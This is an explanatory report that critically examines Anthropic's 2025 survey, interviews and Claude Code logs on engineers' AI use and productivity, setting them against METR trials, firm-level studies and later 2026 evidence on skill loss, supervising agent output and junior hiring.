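# Anthropic's 2025 study of how AI is changing its engineers' work

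## How Anthropic studied its own engineers in August 2025

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about how they used AI at work, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of sessions with its coding software. It published the results on 2 December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). On average, respondents estimated that they used Claude, the company's AI model, in about 60% of their work and got about 50% more done because of it. Some worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's output. Because these engineers build AI systems, their answers also bear on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

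Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude models and sells access to them. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, gives that purpose as responsibly developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

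Much of the study concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to finish a task. For example, an engineer might ask Claude Code to find out why a program fails to load one of its modules. Claude opens some files, edits one, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Each of those actions is a tool call. When Claude stops, the engineer corrects it or asks for something else. The stored record of the whole session is a transcript. If the engineer likes the new code, they propose adding it to the shared codebase in a pull request, which is merged once the code is added. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 later Claude Code sessions, reports that people usually make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those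 about how to do it.

### Who wrote the report, and what the company stood to gain

Saffron Huang led the project, analysed the data and wrote the text, and she and Bryan Seethor designed the survey and interviews. The other authors are Esin Durmus, Kunal Handa, Miles McCain, Michael Stern and Deep Ganguli. Their earlier research had looked at AI in the labour market as a whole, and they now wanted to look closely at some of the earliest adopters, their own colleagues. They acknowledged that these colleagues were privileged, because they had early access to new tools and worked in a fairly stable field, but thought the results might still give other workplaces an early warning. They also promised to extend the research beyond engineers, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) did so ten months later.

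The best models staff had in August 2025 were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. By December, the researchers were warning that newer models might have changed the patterns they described.

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team produced the report. According to its page, *Societal Impacts*, the team studies how AI affects people and uses what it learns to improve the company's models and products. Those products include Claude Code, the tool under study, which began as an internal experiment and went on general release in May 2025. On the day the report appeared, Anthropic announced that it was buying Bun, a maker of software tools for programmers, and that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue. As Willison (2025) explained in *Anthropic acquires Bun*, this means that a month's revenue would add up to $1 billion if it continued for a year.

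Anthropic's commercial stake in such findings has grown since the study. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, with 80% of it from sales billed by usage, so a finding that engineers use Claude heavily and get more done is good advertising. That is a reason to look closely at how the researchers got each number, though it is not evidence that they slanted the results. They also published plenty of material that would not help market Claude, including one engineer's remark about coming to work every day to put themselves out of a job.

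### Where the data came from

Anthropic collected the 132 survey responses in two ways. It posted the survey in several internal channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and got 68 responses. This is convenience sampling, because the sample is whoever saw the post and chose to answer. Anthropic also picked 20 varied teams from the organisation chart, in both research and product work, and sent direct messages to between five and ten people on each. It reports 207 messages and 64 replies, a response rate of 31%. (Twenty teams of at most ten people make 200, so one of those numbers must be approximate.) Choosing teams for variety is purposive sampling. It protects against hearing from only one part of the company, but the people who reply may still not be typical of their teams.

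The response rate for the Slack half can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the posts. The report also omits the number of engineers and researchers Anthropic employed at the time, so readers can't work out what share of them the 132 respondents represent.

Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded. All 53 had also filled in the survey, so the interviews help explain the survey answers but are not an independent sample. Anthropic released the survey form but no interview guide, and the report mostly summarises the interviews with words like "some" and "many" instead of counts. The report does not specify whether a person or software asked the questions. Two days after publishing it, Anthropic introduced an automated interviewer built on Claude, but neither publication connects that tool to the staff interviews.

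The third source was 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The researchers analysed them with a tool designed to reveal patterns of use while protecting users' privacy. They sorted the transcripts by type of task, such as debugging or building a new feature, and scored the difficulty of each from 1, for basic edits, to 5, for work that would take a human expert weeks or months. They also counted how many times the human stepped in and found the longest run of tool calls that Claude made without human input. The report does not compare the difficulty scores with ratings by human engineers.

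The survey went to engineers and researchers, while the log analysis also includes non-technical employees, who used Claude Code for jobs such as troubleshooting network problems. The logs exclude everything staff did with Claude in an ordinary chat window. The log analysis counts transcripts, so someone who runs thirty sessions a week affects the results far more than someone who runs two, whereas the survey counts each person once.

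### The questionnaire

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* has 24 questions. The first six are background questions on the respondent's name, years of software engineering experience, number of direct reports, team, balance between research and engineering work, and start date at Anthropic. The next two cover AI use 12 months earlier, followed by a longer block about current use and two questions about the year ahead.

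Respondents reported how much of their work involved Claude by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. The report gives averages of 28% for a year earlier and 59% for August 2025. To calculate these, the researchers must have assigned a number to each range, presumably the midpoint, but the report does not explain this step. With midpoints, an average could be off by as much as 10 points if everyone's true figure lay at the same end of their range. An error that large is unlikely, but the second digit of "59%" means very little. More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. This was the lowest range available, so it includes both engineers who can delegate nothing and those who can delegate a fifth of their work.

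The productivity question has eight options: one for getting less done than before, one for no significant change, and six for gains, from "0-20% more done in the same time" to more than 100%. This imbalance would tend to raise the average in two ways. Respondents who are unsure may take the middle of the list as normal, and the middle options are gains of 20–40% and 40–60%. Losses also have only one option, so respondents whom Claude slowed down slightly give the same answer as those it slowed down badly. The top option has no upper limit, so anyone calculating an average has to choose a value for it.

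Two further questions cover Claude's effect on time spent and volume of output for each of eleven kinds of task, such as refactoring (restructuring existing code) and writing documentation. The form gives lines of code, documents written and plots made as examples of output, with the caveat that lines of code are not always a good measure. A note above the answer columns equates less output with being less productive, so an engineer who used Claude to reach the same result with less code would have had trouble recording that as an improvement.

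The figures for "12 months ago" are what respondents recalled in August 2025, on the same form where they gave their current figures. There was no earlier survey. The questions about the past cover "Claude/other AI tools", and those about the present cover only Claude, yet the report presents both as use of Claude. This mismatch would understate the growth in Claude use, because people who relied on a competitor's model in 2024 would have raised the starting figure.

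### How the weaknesses could push the results

The researchers list most of these problems in an appendix. On self-selection, they say that people who were especially engaged with Claude, or who had strong opinions of either kind, were probably more likely to respond. Because Anthropic makes Claude, enthusiasts seem likely to have outnumbered critics, which would inflate the averages for both use and productivity. Equal numbers of each would have spread out the answers but barely moved the averages. Of the 207 people who got a direct message, 64 responded and 143 did not. If, hypothetically, those who responded used Claude in 60% of their work on average and the others in 40%, the average for all 207 would be about 46%. Comparing the Slack volunteers with the people contacted directly would have given some indication of how much this matters, but the report treats all 132 respondents as one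 group. Taking the first 53 for interviews probably makes the bias stronger, because the keenest people tend to reply soonest.

The report also acknowledges that named employees may have inflated their praise of their employer's product, which would again push the reported figures for productivity and use upward. Delegation figures could be biased the other way, a possibility the report does not discuss. An engineer who says under their own name that Claude could take over 80% of their work implies that the company may not need them, or that they do not check their code. So the low figures for full delegation may be somewhat too low. The fears people voiced in interviews probably don't deserve extra weight just because the speakers had no anonymity. Anthropic's leaders publicly warn about the effects of AI, so an employee there probably risks less by sounding worried than one elsewhere would.

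Memory could distort the year-on-year comparison in either direction. People who feel that their work has changed completely may remember using AI less a year earlier than they actually did, which exaggerates growth. Others may start from their current habits and adjust too little, which understates it. The authors acknowledge the distortion but do not suggest a direction. Anyone who joined Anthropic after August 2024 was also recalling a different job, or none. The form collected starting dates, so the authors could have excluded those people, but the report does not mention doing so.

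The logs avoid all of these biases, and the researchers advise reading the survey alongside them. However, the sampling shows only shares of use, not amounts. Suppose staff ran 1,000 sessions in February, 400 of them for debugging, and 4,000 sessions in August, 1,200 of them for debugging. Debugging's share would have fallen from 40% to 30% while the amount tripled. New features actually rose from 14% to 37% of Claude Code use, but the researchers caution that this need not mean more feature work in total, because teams may have started to use the tool for different things. The February records date from three months before the tool's general release, so the two samples may also differ in who was using it, and it is not known whether the newcomers brought easier or harder tasks.

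The Claude Code logs show which tasks people give to Claude and how long it works unaided, but they cannot show whether an engineer gets 50% more done, because they contain no measure of finished work. For that, Anthropic uses a separate company statistic, merged pull requests per engineer per day, and the respondents' own judgement, which it says to take "with a grain of salt". *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a reason for that caution. Of 1,250 professionals outside the company, 65% described AI's main role in their work as helping them with a task and 35% as doing the task for them, while logs of Claude conversations showed a nearly even split. The two sets of people were different, which may explain part of the gap, but Anthropic also suggests that people may see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is. For future studies of its own staff, the company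 recommends anonymous responses and better-tested questions.

### Questions without published results

The report leaves out several of the answers Anthropic collected, including those to the last two questions. These asked respondents to estimate how much of their work would involve Claude 12 months later, and how much they would then be able to delegate fully. August 2026 has now passed, so the company could compare those forecasts with what happened, which would show whether its engineers tend to overestimate or underestimate the pace of change. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) includes staff forecasts from a different survey, in which more than half of Anthropic staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do at work, against 5% of US workers. That survey covered a different date, so it cannot replace the missing results.

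The report also doesn't break down survey results by years of experience, or separate researchers from engineers. The sample may have been too small, since 132 people spread over five bands of experience average about 26 per band, and the least experienced band may have had far fewer. But several interviewees believed that relying on Claude was riskier for junior engineers than for senior ones, and the survey had the data for at least a rough comparison of how the two groups used it. The published average also combines people who mostly write product code with people who mostly design and run experiments, though a 50% gain in one group would mean something different for the pace of AI development than the same gain in the other.

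## What the engineers reported and how far the 50% figure can be trusted

The engineers and researchers Anthropic surveyed reported using Claude for 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. The estimates are good evidence that they felt a large and growing benefit, but weak evidence of its actual size. In a randomised trial the same year, developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Also, some of the extra work at Anthropic consisted of tasks that nobody would have bothered to do before.

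Anthropic also reports that the people who used Claude most tended to claim the largest productivity gains, and that 14% of respondents claimed gains above 100%. Heavy use may well have caused the large gains, but an enthusiast would probably report both heavy use and large gains even if one hadn't caused the other.

### Time, output and delegation

For almost every type of task, respondents reported that, on balance, they spent slightly less time and produced much more output with Claude. For example, an engineer might spend a little less of the week on debugging and still fix many more bugs. Respondents answered on a scale from "significant decrease" to "significant increase", so their answers show the direction and rough size of the changes but not a percentage.

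Some people spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, which the averages don't show. They mostly attributed this to debugging and cleaning up Claude's code, and to the effort of understanding code they had not written. One described getting stuck after "vibe coding", which means letting the AI write a program without following the code closely. Others had better reasons. One persisted with tasks they would previously have abandoned immediately, and another tested their work more thoroughly. So the extra time was not always a loss. Anthropic also does not know what people did with the time they saved, so those savings can't all be counted as gains.

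Anthropic's survey did not define "fully delegate", so the respondents who chose 0–20%, more than half of the total, may not all have meant the same thing. Some may have taken it to mean no checking at all, and others only a quick check. In interviews, staff said they handed over work that was easy to check, self-contained, unimportant or dull. They kept high-level design and decisions that depended on taste or on knowing how the company works. One would not use Claude for anything that took less than ten minutes, because explaining the background would take too long. Many expected to hand over more as the models improved.

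### Claude Code sessions in February and August

The logs fit with staff giving Claude harder work and stepping in less often.

| Claude Code transcripts | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average task difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Average longest run of tool calls without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Average number of human turns | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Share of transcripts that involve new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
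| Share that involve code design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

A typical task at a difficulty of 3.2 was finding out why a Python program could not load a module. A typical task at 3.8 was building a caching system, which stores data so that a program can fetch it faster.

Anthropic concludes that Claude needed less oversight, and thinks it plausible that this drove the productivity gains. The first claim goes a little beyond the data. A human turn is a message to Claude, so an engineer who spends an hour reading the finished code adds no turns. In the logs, engineers interrupted Claude less, but they may have checked its work just as much afterwards. On the second claim, Anthropic did not report whether the engineers whose sessions changed most also had the largest productivity gains.

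### What the averages mean

The 59% figure is the share of work in which engineers used Claude, which can be larger than the share Claude did. An engineer who asks Claude to explain a file and then spends the afternoon rewriting it by hand could count the whole job as involving Claude. Understanding code was the second most common daily use of Claude, reported by 42% of respondents, after debugging at 55%.

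The estimated productivity gain from AI more than doubled in a year, from 20% to 50%. If those estimates are right, an engineer who would have produced 100 units of work without AI produced 120 in 2024 and 150 in 2025, so productivity itself rose by 25%.

The 50% average also depends on the value the researchers gave to the open-ended top answer, which Anthropic did not publish. For example, counting the 14% who chose that answer as +200% instead of +110% raises the average by about 13 points (14% of 90). For the overall average to be 50%, the other 86% of respondents must have averaged about 40% if the researchers used +110%, but only about 26% if they used +200%. Had Anthropic published the number of people who chose each answer, readers could have worked out which value was used.

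### Work nobody would otherwise have done

Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. That comes to about 16% of all their work. The survey told them to count work only if no one would have done it without Claude. They mentioned interactive data dashboards, extra documentation and tests, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. In the logs, Anthropic classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as fixes to "papercuts", the small annoyances that teams usually put off.

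For example, suppose an engineer's output rises from 100 units to 150. If 59% of the new total is Claude-assisted, that is about 89 units, and 27% of those, or about 24, are work nobody would otherwise have done. The other 26 extra units are more of the usual work. If each of those 24 units is worth as much as a unit of the usual work, the engineer is 50% more productive. If each is worth half as much, the gain is 38%, and if they are worth nothing, it is 26%. These numbers are rough because they treat shares of work as shares of output, which the survey did not measure.

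New work can generally be expected to be worth less than the work already being done. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a software engineer with an eight-hour day. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value is somewhere between the two. The engineer could have written more pull requests before and chose not to, so the extra four are presumably worth less than the first four.

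The gap widens as AI gets better at particular tasks. If a pull request that used to take five hours now took one, the two figures would be 67% and 200%. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that people do only because AI has made it quick. METR assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time sensibly, which they may not.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR suspects that people in Anthropic's surveys were thinking of their new mix of tasks, which would make their estimates too high. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, describes colleagues producing plenty of "barely useful code" that they would never have written by hand. In one case,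 somebody redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

Some of the new work at Anthropic was probably worth far more than that. The pre-training team, which helps to train Claude, used 54.6% of its Claude Code sessions to build new features, and much of this was running extra experiments. One experiment that finds a better way to train a model could be worth more than months of routine coding. Anthropic did not ask respondents to value the new work, so the survey can't show how much of it led to discoveries rather than dashboards.

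### METR's trials with experienced developers

A randomised trial can check whether developers are right about how much AI speeds them up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one run for METR with 16 developers. Each developer listed real jobs, such as bug fixes, in a large open-source project they knew well. The 246 jobs took two hours on average. For nearly all of them, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

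Before the study, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and it may not apply to Anthropic's staff, who had newer models. The developers' mistake is more worrying for the survey than the slowdown. They had just done the work, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and their estimate was off by about 40 percentage points. That error can't be subtracted from Anthropic's 50%, because the people, tools and tasks were different, but it shows that even confident self-reports are weak evidence of time saved.

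Anthropic replies that its staff choose suitable tasks for Claude. The developers in METR's study did badly with AI partly because their projects were large and complex and much of what they knew about the code was not written down. Anthropic's staff said they avoided giving Claude work like that. The company suggests that its engineers have learned to delegate well, and that the METR study did not account for this skill.

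But METR's developers could also use as much or as little AI as they thought helpful on jobs that allowed it. They used none in 16.4% of the AI-allowed jobs whose screen recordings METR labelled. If they had judged well, they would have stopped using AI wherever it slowed them down, and they could hardly have been slower on average than without it. Becker and colleagues suggest that over-optimism led them to use it too much. Anthropic's engineers may choose better, since they had more practice with Claude, but their account of how they choose is also self-reported.

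This does not fully refute the reply. Several METR developers said that being in an experiment sometimes made them overuse AI. The developers also had to list their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI on them, whereas an engineer at Anthropic can often pick a different task. Only 44% of the METR developers had used Cursor, the main tool, before.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, the same month as Anthropic's survey. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first study, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

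Getting 50% more done in the same time means each task takes a third less time. That figure falls within the range for the returning developers but not the range for the new recruits. However, both estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. METR (2026) therefore calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup had grown.

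*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample. This rough test suggests that choosing suitable tasks helps, as Anthropic argues, though the missing tasks make it hard to know by how much.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) later compared two AI models by giving all participants the same task. They had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This suggests that better models have brought further gains since Anthropic's survey. But everyone in the pilot used AI, so its results can't be used to check the original 50% figure.

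### Pull requests and finished software

Anthropic's other support for the 50% comes from its own records. When it adopted Claude Code across its engineering organisation, merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67%, which the company says "roughly corroborates" the survey. This figure doesn't depend on anyone's memory or mood, so it is hard to believe that nothing had changed. But it comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Anthropic gives no dates for the comparison, and new models, new staff or new team habits could all have affected the result. The figure also matches the survey only loosely, since a rise from 20% to 50% in the gain from AI implies that output grew by 25% over the year, well short of 67%.

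Counting pull requests doesn't measure output, because engineers can split the same change into three pull requests instead of one, and a fix for a minor annoyance counts as much as a major feature. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, classes Anthropic's figure as a measure of volume, not of productivity in the strict sense. Anthropic partly concedes this in *Comprendere l'impatto di Claude Code con le metriche di contribuzione*, which announces a feature that counts customers' pull requests. The company calls them "an incomplete measure" but also "a close proxy" for what engineering teams care about.

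Evidence from other developers counts against the second description. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. After adopting interactive agents such as Claude Code, developers wrote 741% more lines of code and made 65% more pull requests, but released only 20% more software. A rise in pull requests close to Anthropic's 67% can therefore go with a much smaller rise in finished products. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's real gain was 20%, because much of its engineers' work goes into internal systems that never have a public release.

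Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar gap inside companies. They used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, covering code, project tasks and calendars from January 2021 to March 2026. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, the researchers could use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares changes at early adopters with changes at firms that adopted later or not at all. This design measures the effect of AI only if the firms would have changed in similar ways without it. The researchers consider this assumption reasonable because firms take very different amounts of time to approve new software.

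After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits (saved changes to the code) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and projects that firms completed in their project-tracking software. Those counts rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. A gain could have been hidden if tasks were getting bigger, but they did not seem to be. Firms could also have used the extra productivity to employ fewer engineers. The researchers found no significant fall in employment, though for engineers they could rule out only a decline of more than 13.8%.

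The 12% ceiling is an average across firms that had bought agents, and it includes engineers who may hardly have used them. Anthropic's staff used Claude heavily and may have gained more. The reason for the small effect probably matters more for Anthropic than its size. Chen and Stratton found that code review had become a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments. An engineer can truthfully report writing much more code while the company finishes only a little more work, because somebody still has to check the code.

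Anthropic has run into the same problem. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in a June 2026 talk that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team down any more, and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks.

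## Skills, supervision and junior jobs, from the 2025 interviews to the 2026 workforce study

Some of the engineers Anthropic interviewed in August 2025 feared they were losing the skills needed to check Claude's code. Nobody has measured whether they were right, but in a January 2026 experiment, programmers who used AI learned less about a tool that was new to them. By August 2026, Anthropic's agents were producing far more than its engineers could read, and juniors made up a much smaller share of its technical hires.

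### What the interviewees gained and lost

The 53 interviewees mostly kept design work for themselves and gave Claude dull or easily checked tasks, but they disagreed about using it outside their own expertise. Some stuck to familiar code, where they could spot mistakes, while others used Claude to fill gaps in their knowledge. One back-end engineer, who normally worked on the parts of a program that users don't see, built a complex user interface with Claude and surprised the company's designers.

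Engineers' trust in Claude usually grew as they used it. One compared this to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now followed even on their daily commute. They had likewise started by asking Claude for code in SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not in Python, which they did. This trust carries a risk because a bug can stay hidden for months, much longer than a driver takes to notice wrong directions. It took experience for a security engineer to see the problem with one of Claude's proposals, which they described as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the idea of a talented junior.

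Several people thought they were learning less. When they debugged by hand, they read documents and code that did nothing to fix the bug but taught them how the system worked. With Claude, they went straight to the problem. Another engineer, who used to explore every setting of a new tool, now had to ask AI about things they could once have recalled in conversation.

The engineers also talked less to each other, though about half of the interviewees said collaboration with their team had not changed. One engineer estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked for help less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

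Many interviewees found it hard to say what their jobs would look like in a few years. One said that at least 70% of their work had shifted to reviewing and revising code. Some planned to specialise to review AI's work properly, and others expected to spend more time on strategy and on reaching agreement with colleagues. One was optimistic about the short term but thought AI would eventually make them irrelevant.

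### Why some engineers were not worried

Other interviewees thought the loss of skills wasn't happening or didn't matter. One said that Claude still made them think problems through and that testing ideas faster had helped them learn. Another was sure their skills were fading but expected to get them back if they needed them. A third rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because they thought the term only made sense if programmers would one day go back to working without AI.

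Engineers who have to write code by hand again may well regain the skill, because they will know that they need to practise. The ability to check code may be harder to recover, since an engineer who can no longer spot a certain kind of error may not notice that they have anything to relearn.

Some engineers saw Claude as the next step in a long history of automating work that programmers once did by hand. Early programmers managed a computer's memory themselves, for example, but modern languages do this automatically. One engineer was glad to have learned such low-level techniques but didn't miss using them. Another pointed out that most engineers had lost a deep understanding of memory as a result of this change.

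One weakness of the comparison is that compilers are more reliable than Claude. A compiler translates a modern language into machine instructions by fixed rules and is very rarely wrong, so programmers hardly ever check its output. Claude has to interpret requests in English, and in 2025 the interviewees were still correcting its mistakes. The comparison will improve as Claude becomes more reliable.

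The interviews record what engineers noticed and feared, but not how much skill they lost, because nobody tested them before or after they started using Claude. Engineers could underestimate or overestimate the loss. The developers in METR's study didn't notice that AI was slowing them down, so Anthropic's engineers might not notice a gradual decline. But an engineer who has to look up a setting may have forgotten only that detail and still be able to judge code. A proper test would have engineers find the faults in a set of programs without AI, then do so again a year later, with a comparison group that used AI less.

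### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic uses the term "paradox of supervision" for the most serious version of the worry. The argument has four steps:

1. Claude makes mistakes that only a skilled engineer will catch.
2. Engineers get that skill by writing and debugging code themselves.
3. The more they rely on Claude, the less of this they do.
4. So their ability to catch mistakes weakens, or never develops, while they depend on it more.

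One interviewee worried much more about being unable to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work alone. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, partly supported this concern in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). He said that Claude tended to struggle most with the most complex tasks people gave it, and that the value of its work depended on the user's expertise in evaluating it.

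The second and third steps are less certain. Reviewing code is also practice, so an engineer who reads Claude's code all day might get better at finding faults in code while getting worse at writing it. Automated tests and other AI reviewers can catch some mistakes, though someone has to judge whether the tests and reviewers are any good.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much the same problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automated whatever they could and left people to monitor the system and take over when it failed. The job was hardest at that point, and operators who rarely ran the process by hand had lost the skill to do it. Bainbridge also warned that the next generation of operators, unlike those of the time, would not have learned by running plants manually. One of Anthropic's senior engineers similarly said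 they could judge Claude's answers because they had learned software engineering "the hard way", and would worry more if they were just starting out.

Bainbridge suggested that operators should regularly take manual control or train on simulators. At least one engineer at Anthropic was already doing something like this, by occasionally working without Claude on a task it could easily have done.

Software engineers can usually take an hour to think, run tests and undo a change, whereas a plant operator may have only minutes. But an operator watches one process with known alarms, while an engineer gets new code every time, and a subtle fault in it may not set off any alarm.

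### An experiment on learning with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic, tested whether AI gets in the way of learning. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had to write two short programs with Trio. A random half could use an AI assistant, which could produce the correct code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the parts of Trio they had just used.

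Participants with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill that matters most for catching Claude's mistakes. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some in that group spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it saved them.

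Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code or kept asking it to fix their errors mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked only conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65% or more. People who asked conceptual questions and fixed their own errors were also fairly quick. But Shen and Tamkin did not assign these ways of working, and only a few people followed each one. More curious participants may have both asked for explanations and learned more.

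The experiment measured how well people learned a new skill and didn't test whether they lost existing ones. Its results therefore apply more to junior engineers, and to senior engineers learning a new tool, than to someone with 25 years of programming experience. Participants took the quiz right after the task, so it is unclear whether the gap would last. The assistant answered questions in a chat window, while Claude Code can do the whole job, so engineers who use Claude Code might learn even less.

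### Agents that write more than anyone can read

In Anthropic's October 2026 study of its workforce, Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, a year after the interviews, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The study drew on staff records, agent logs, calendars, Slack messages, hiring managers' notes and interviews with 17 employees, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit*, a newsletter article about the study (Dominguez, 2026).

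Accounts of the study differ on when agents first overtook people. Dominguez gives March 2026, counting both the agents that employees direct and those that run on their own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article from 23 October, gives May. May is probably when employee-directed agents alone overtook people, since the six-to-one figure for August covers only those agents.

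An agent hour is not equivalent to an hour of human work. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the researchers left out waits of more than 30 minutes and assumed that employees worked 40 hours a week. Shorter waits therefore seem to count as agent time, which could matter a lot because agents spent 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. If they also spent 80% of the counted hours waiting, six agent hours would contain only 1.2 hours of activity. The true amount of activity is probably higher, since the 80% may include some of the waits that were left out.

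*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports the study's estimate of how long an employee would need to read one week's output from their agents. At 250 words a minute, it would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of their agents' output.

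Engineers don't need to read all of this. Much of it is presumably commands, intermediate drafts and failed attempts, and the final code is far shorter. But understanding code takes longer than reading prose at 250 words a minute, and the discarded steps can show how an agent reached its answer. Engineers therefore have to choose what to check, which takes good judgement about where mistakes are likely. Bainbridge anticipated this too, arguing that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can follow, the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

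Employees responded by building tools to keep track of their agents and by having agents review one another. Such "meta-work" rose from 10% of employee-directed sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The 22% is a share of sessions, though Bot Mutiny describes it as a share of employees' time. One employee told the researchers about "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

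Engineers also committed code five times as fast as six months earlier. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, to separate the effect of AI from other changes. Output jumped after engineers adopted agents. The researchers caution that more code need not mean better code and that engineers chose when to adopt agents. Some may have started using them just when they had a lot to write.

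The study looked for a fall in code quality. Engineers removed or reversed code written by agents about as often as handwritten code from the same month and the same part of the codebase. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but it is weaker evidence about subtle ones, which engineers may not have noticed.

People without technical jobs were also producing code. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the average non-technical employee used AI for coding twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month by May 2026. Many of these employees never had the skills that the engineers fear losing, so they must rely on tests, other agents or a colleague to find mistakes.

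### Fewer juniors among new hires

The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Anthropic tripled in size in a year and its technical hiring kept growing, so it may not have hired fewer juniors. Hiring 27 juniors among 100 technical staff one year and 27 among 300 the next, for example, would produce the same drop in the share of hires.

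Other evidence suggests that demand for juniors did fall. Job postings for them dropped sharply after December 2025. In an April 2026 Anthropic survey, roughly one in three of the company's machine learning managers and one in five of its software engineering managers said AI had led them to hire less. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments. Claude now does that work, he said, so the company gains more from hiring people with good intuition.

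Dominguez reports that juniors still made up about a quarter of hires in non-technical departments. That is hard to explain if the whole company was just seeking more experienced staff, as a fast-growing company preparing to sell shares might anyway. One manager also said that a new model had almost overnight changed what they were looking for in performance engineers, who make software run faster.

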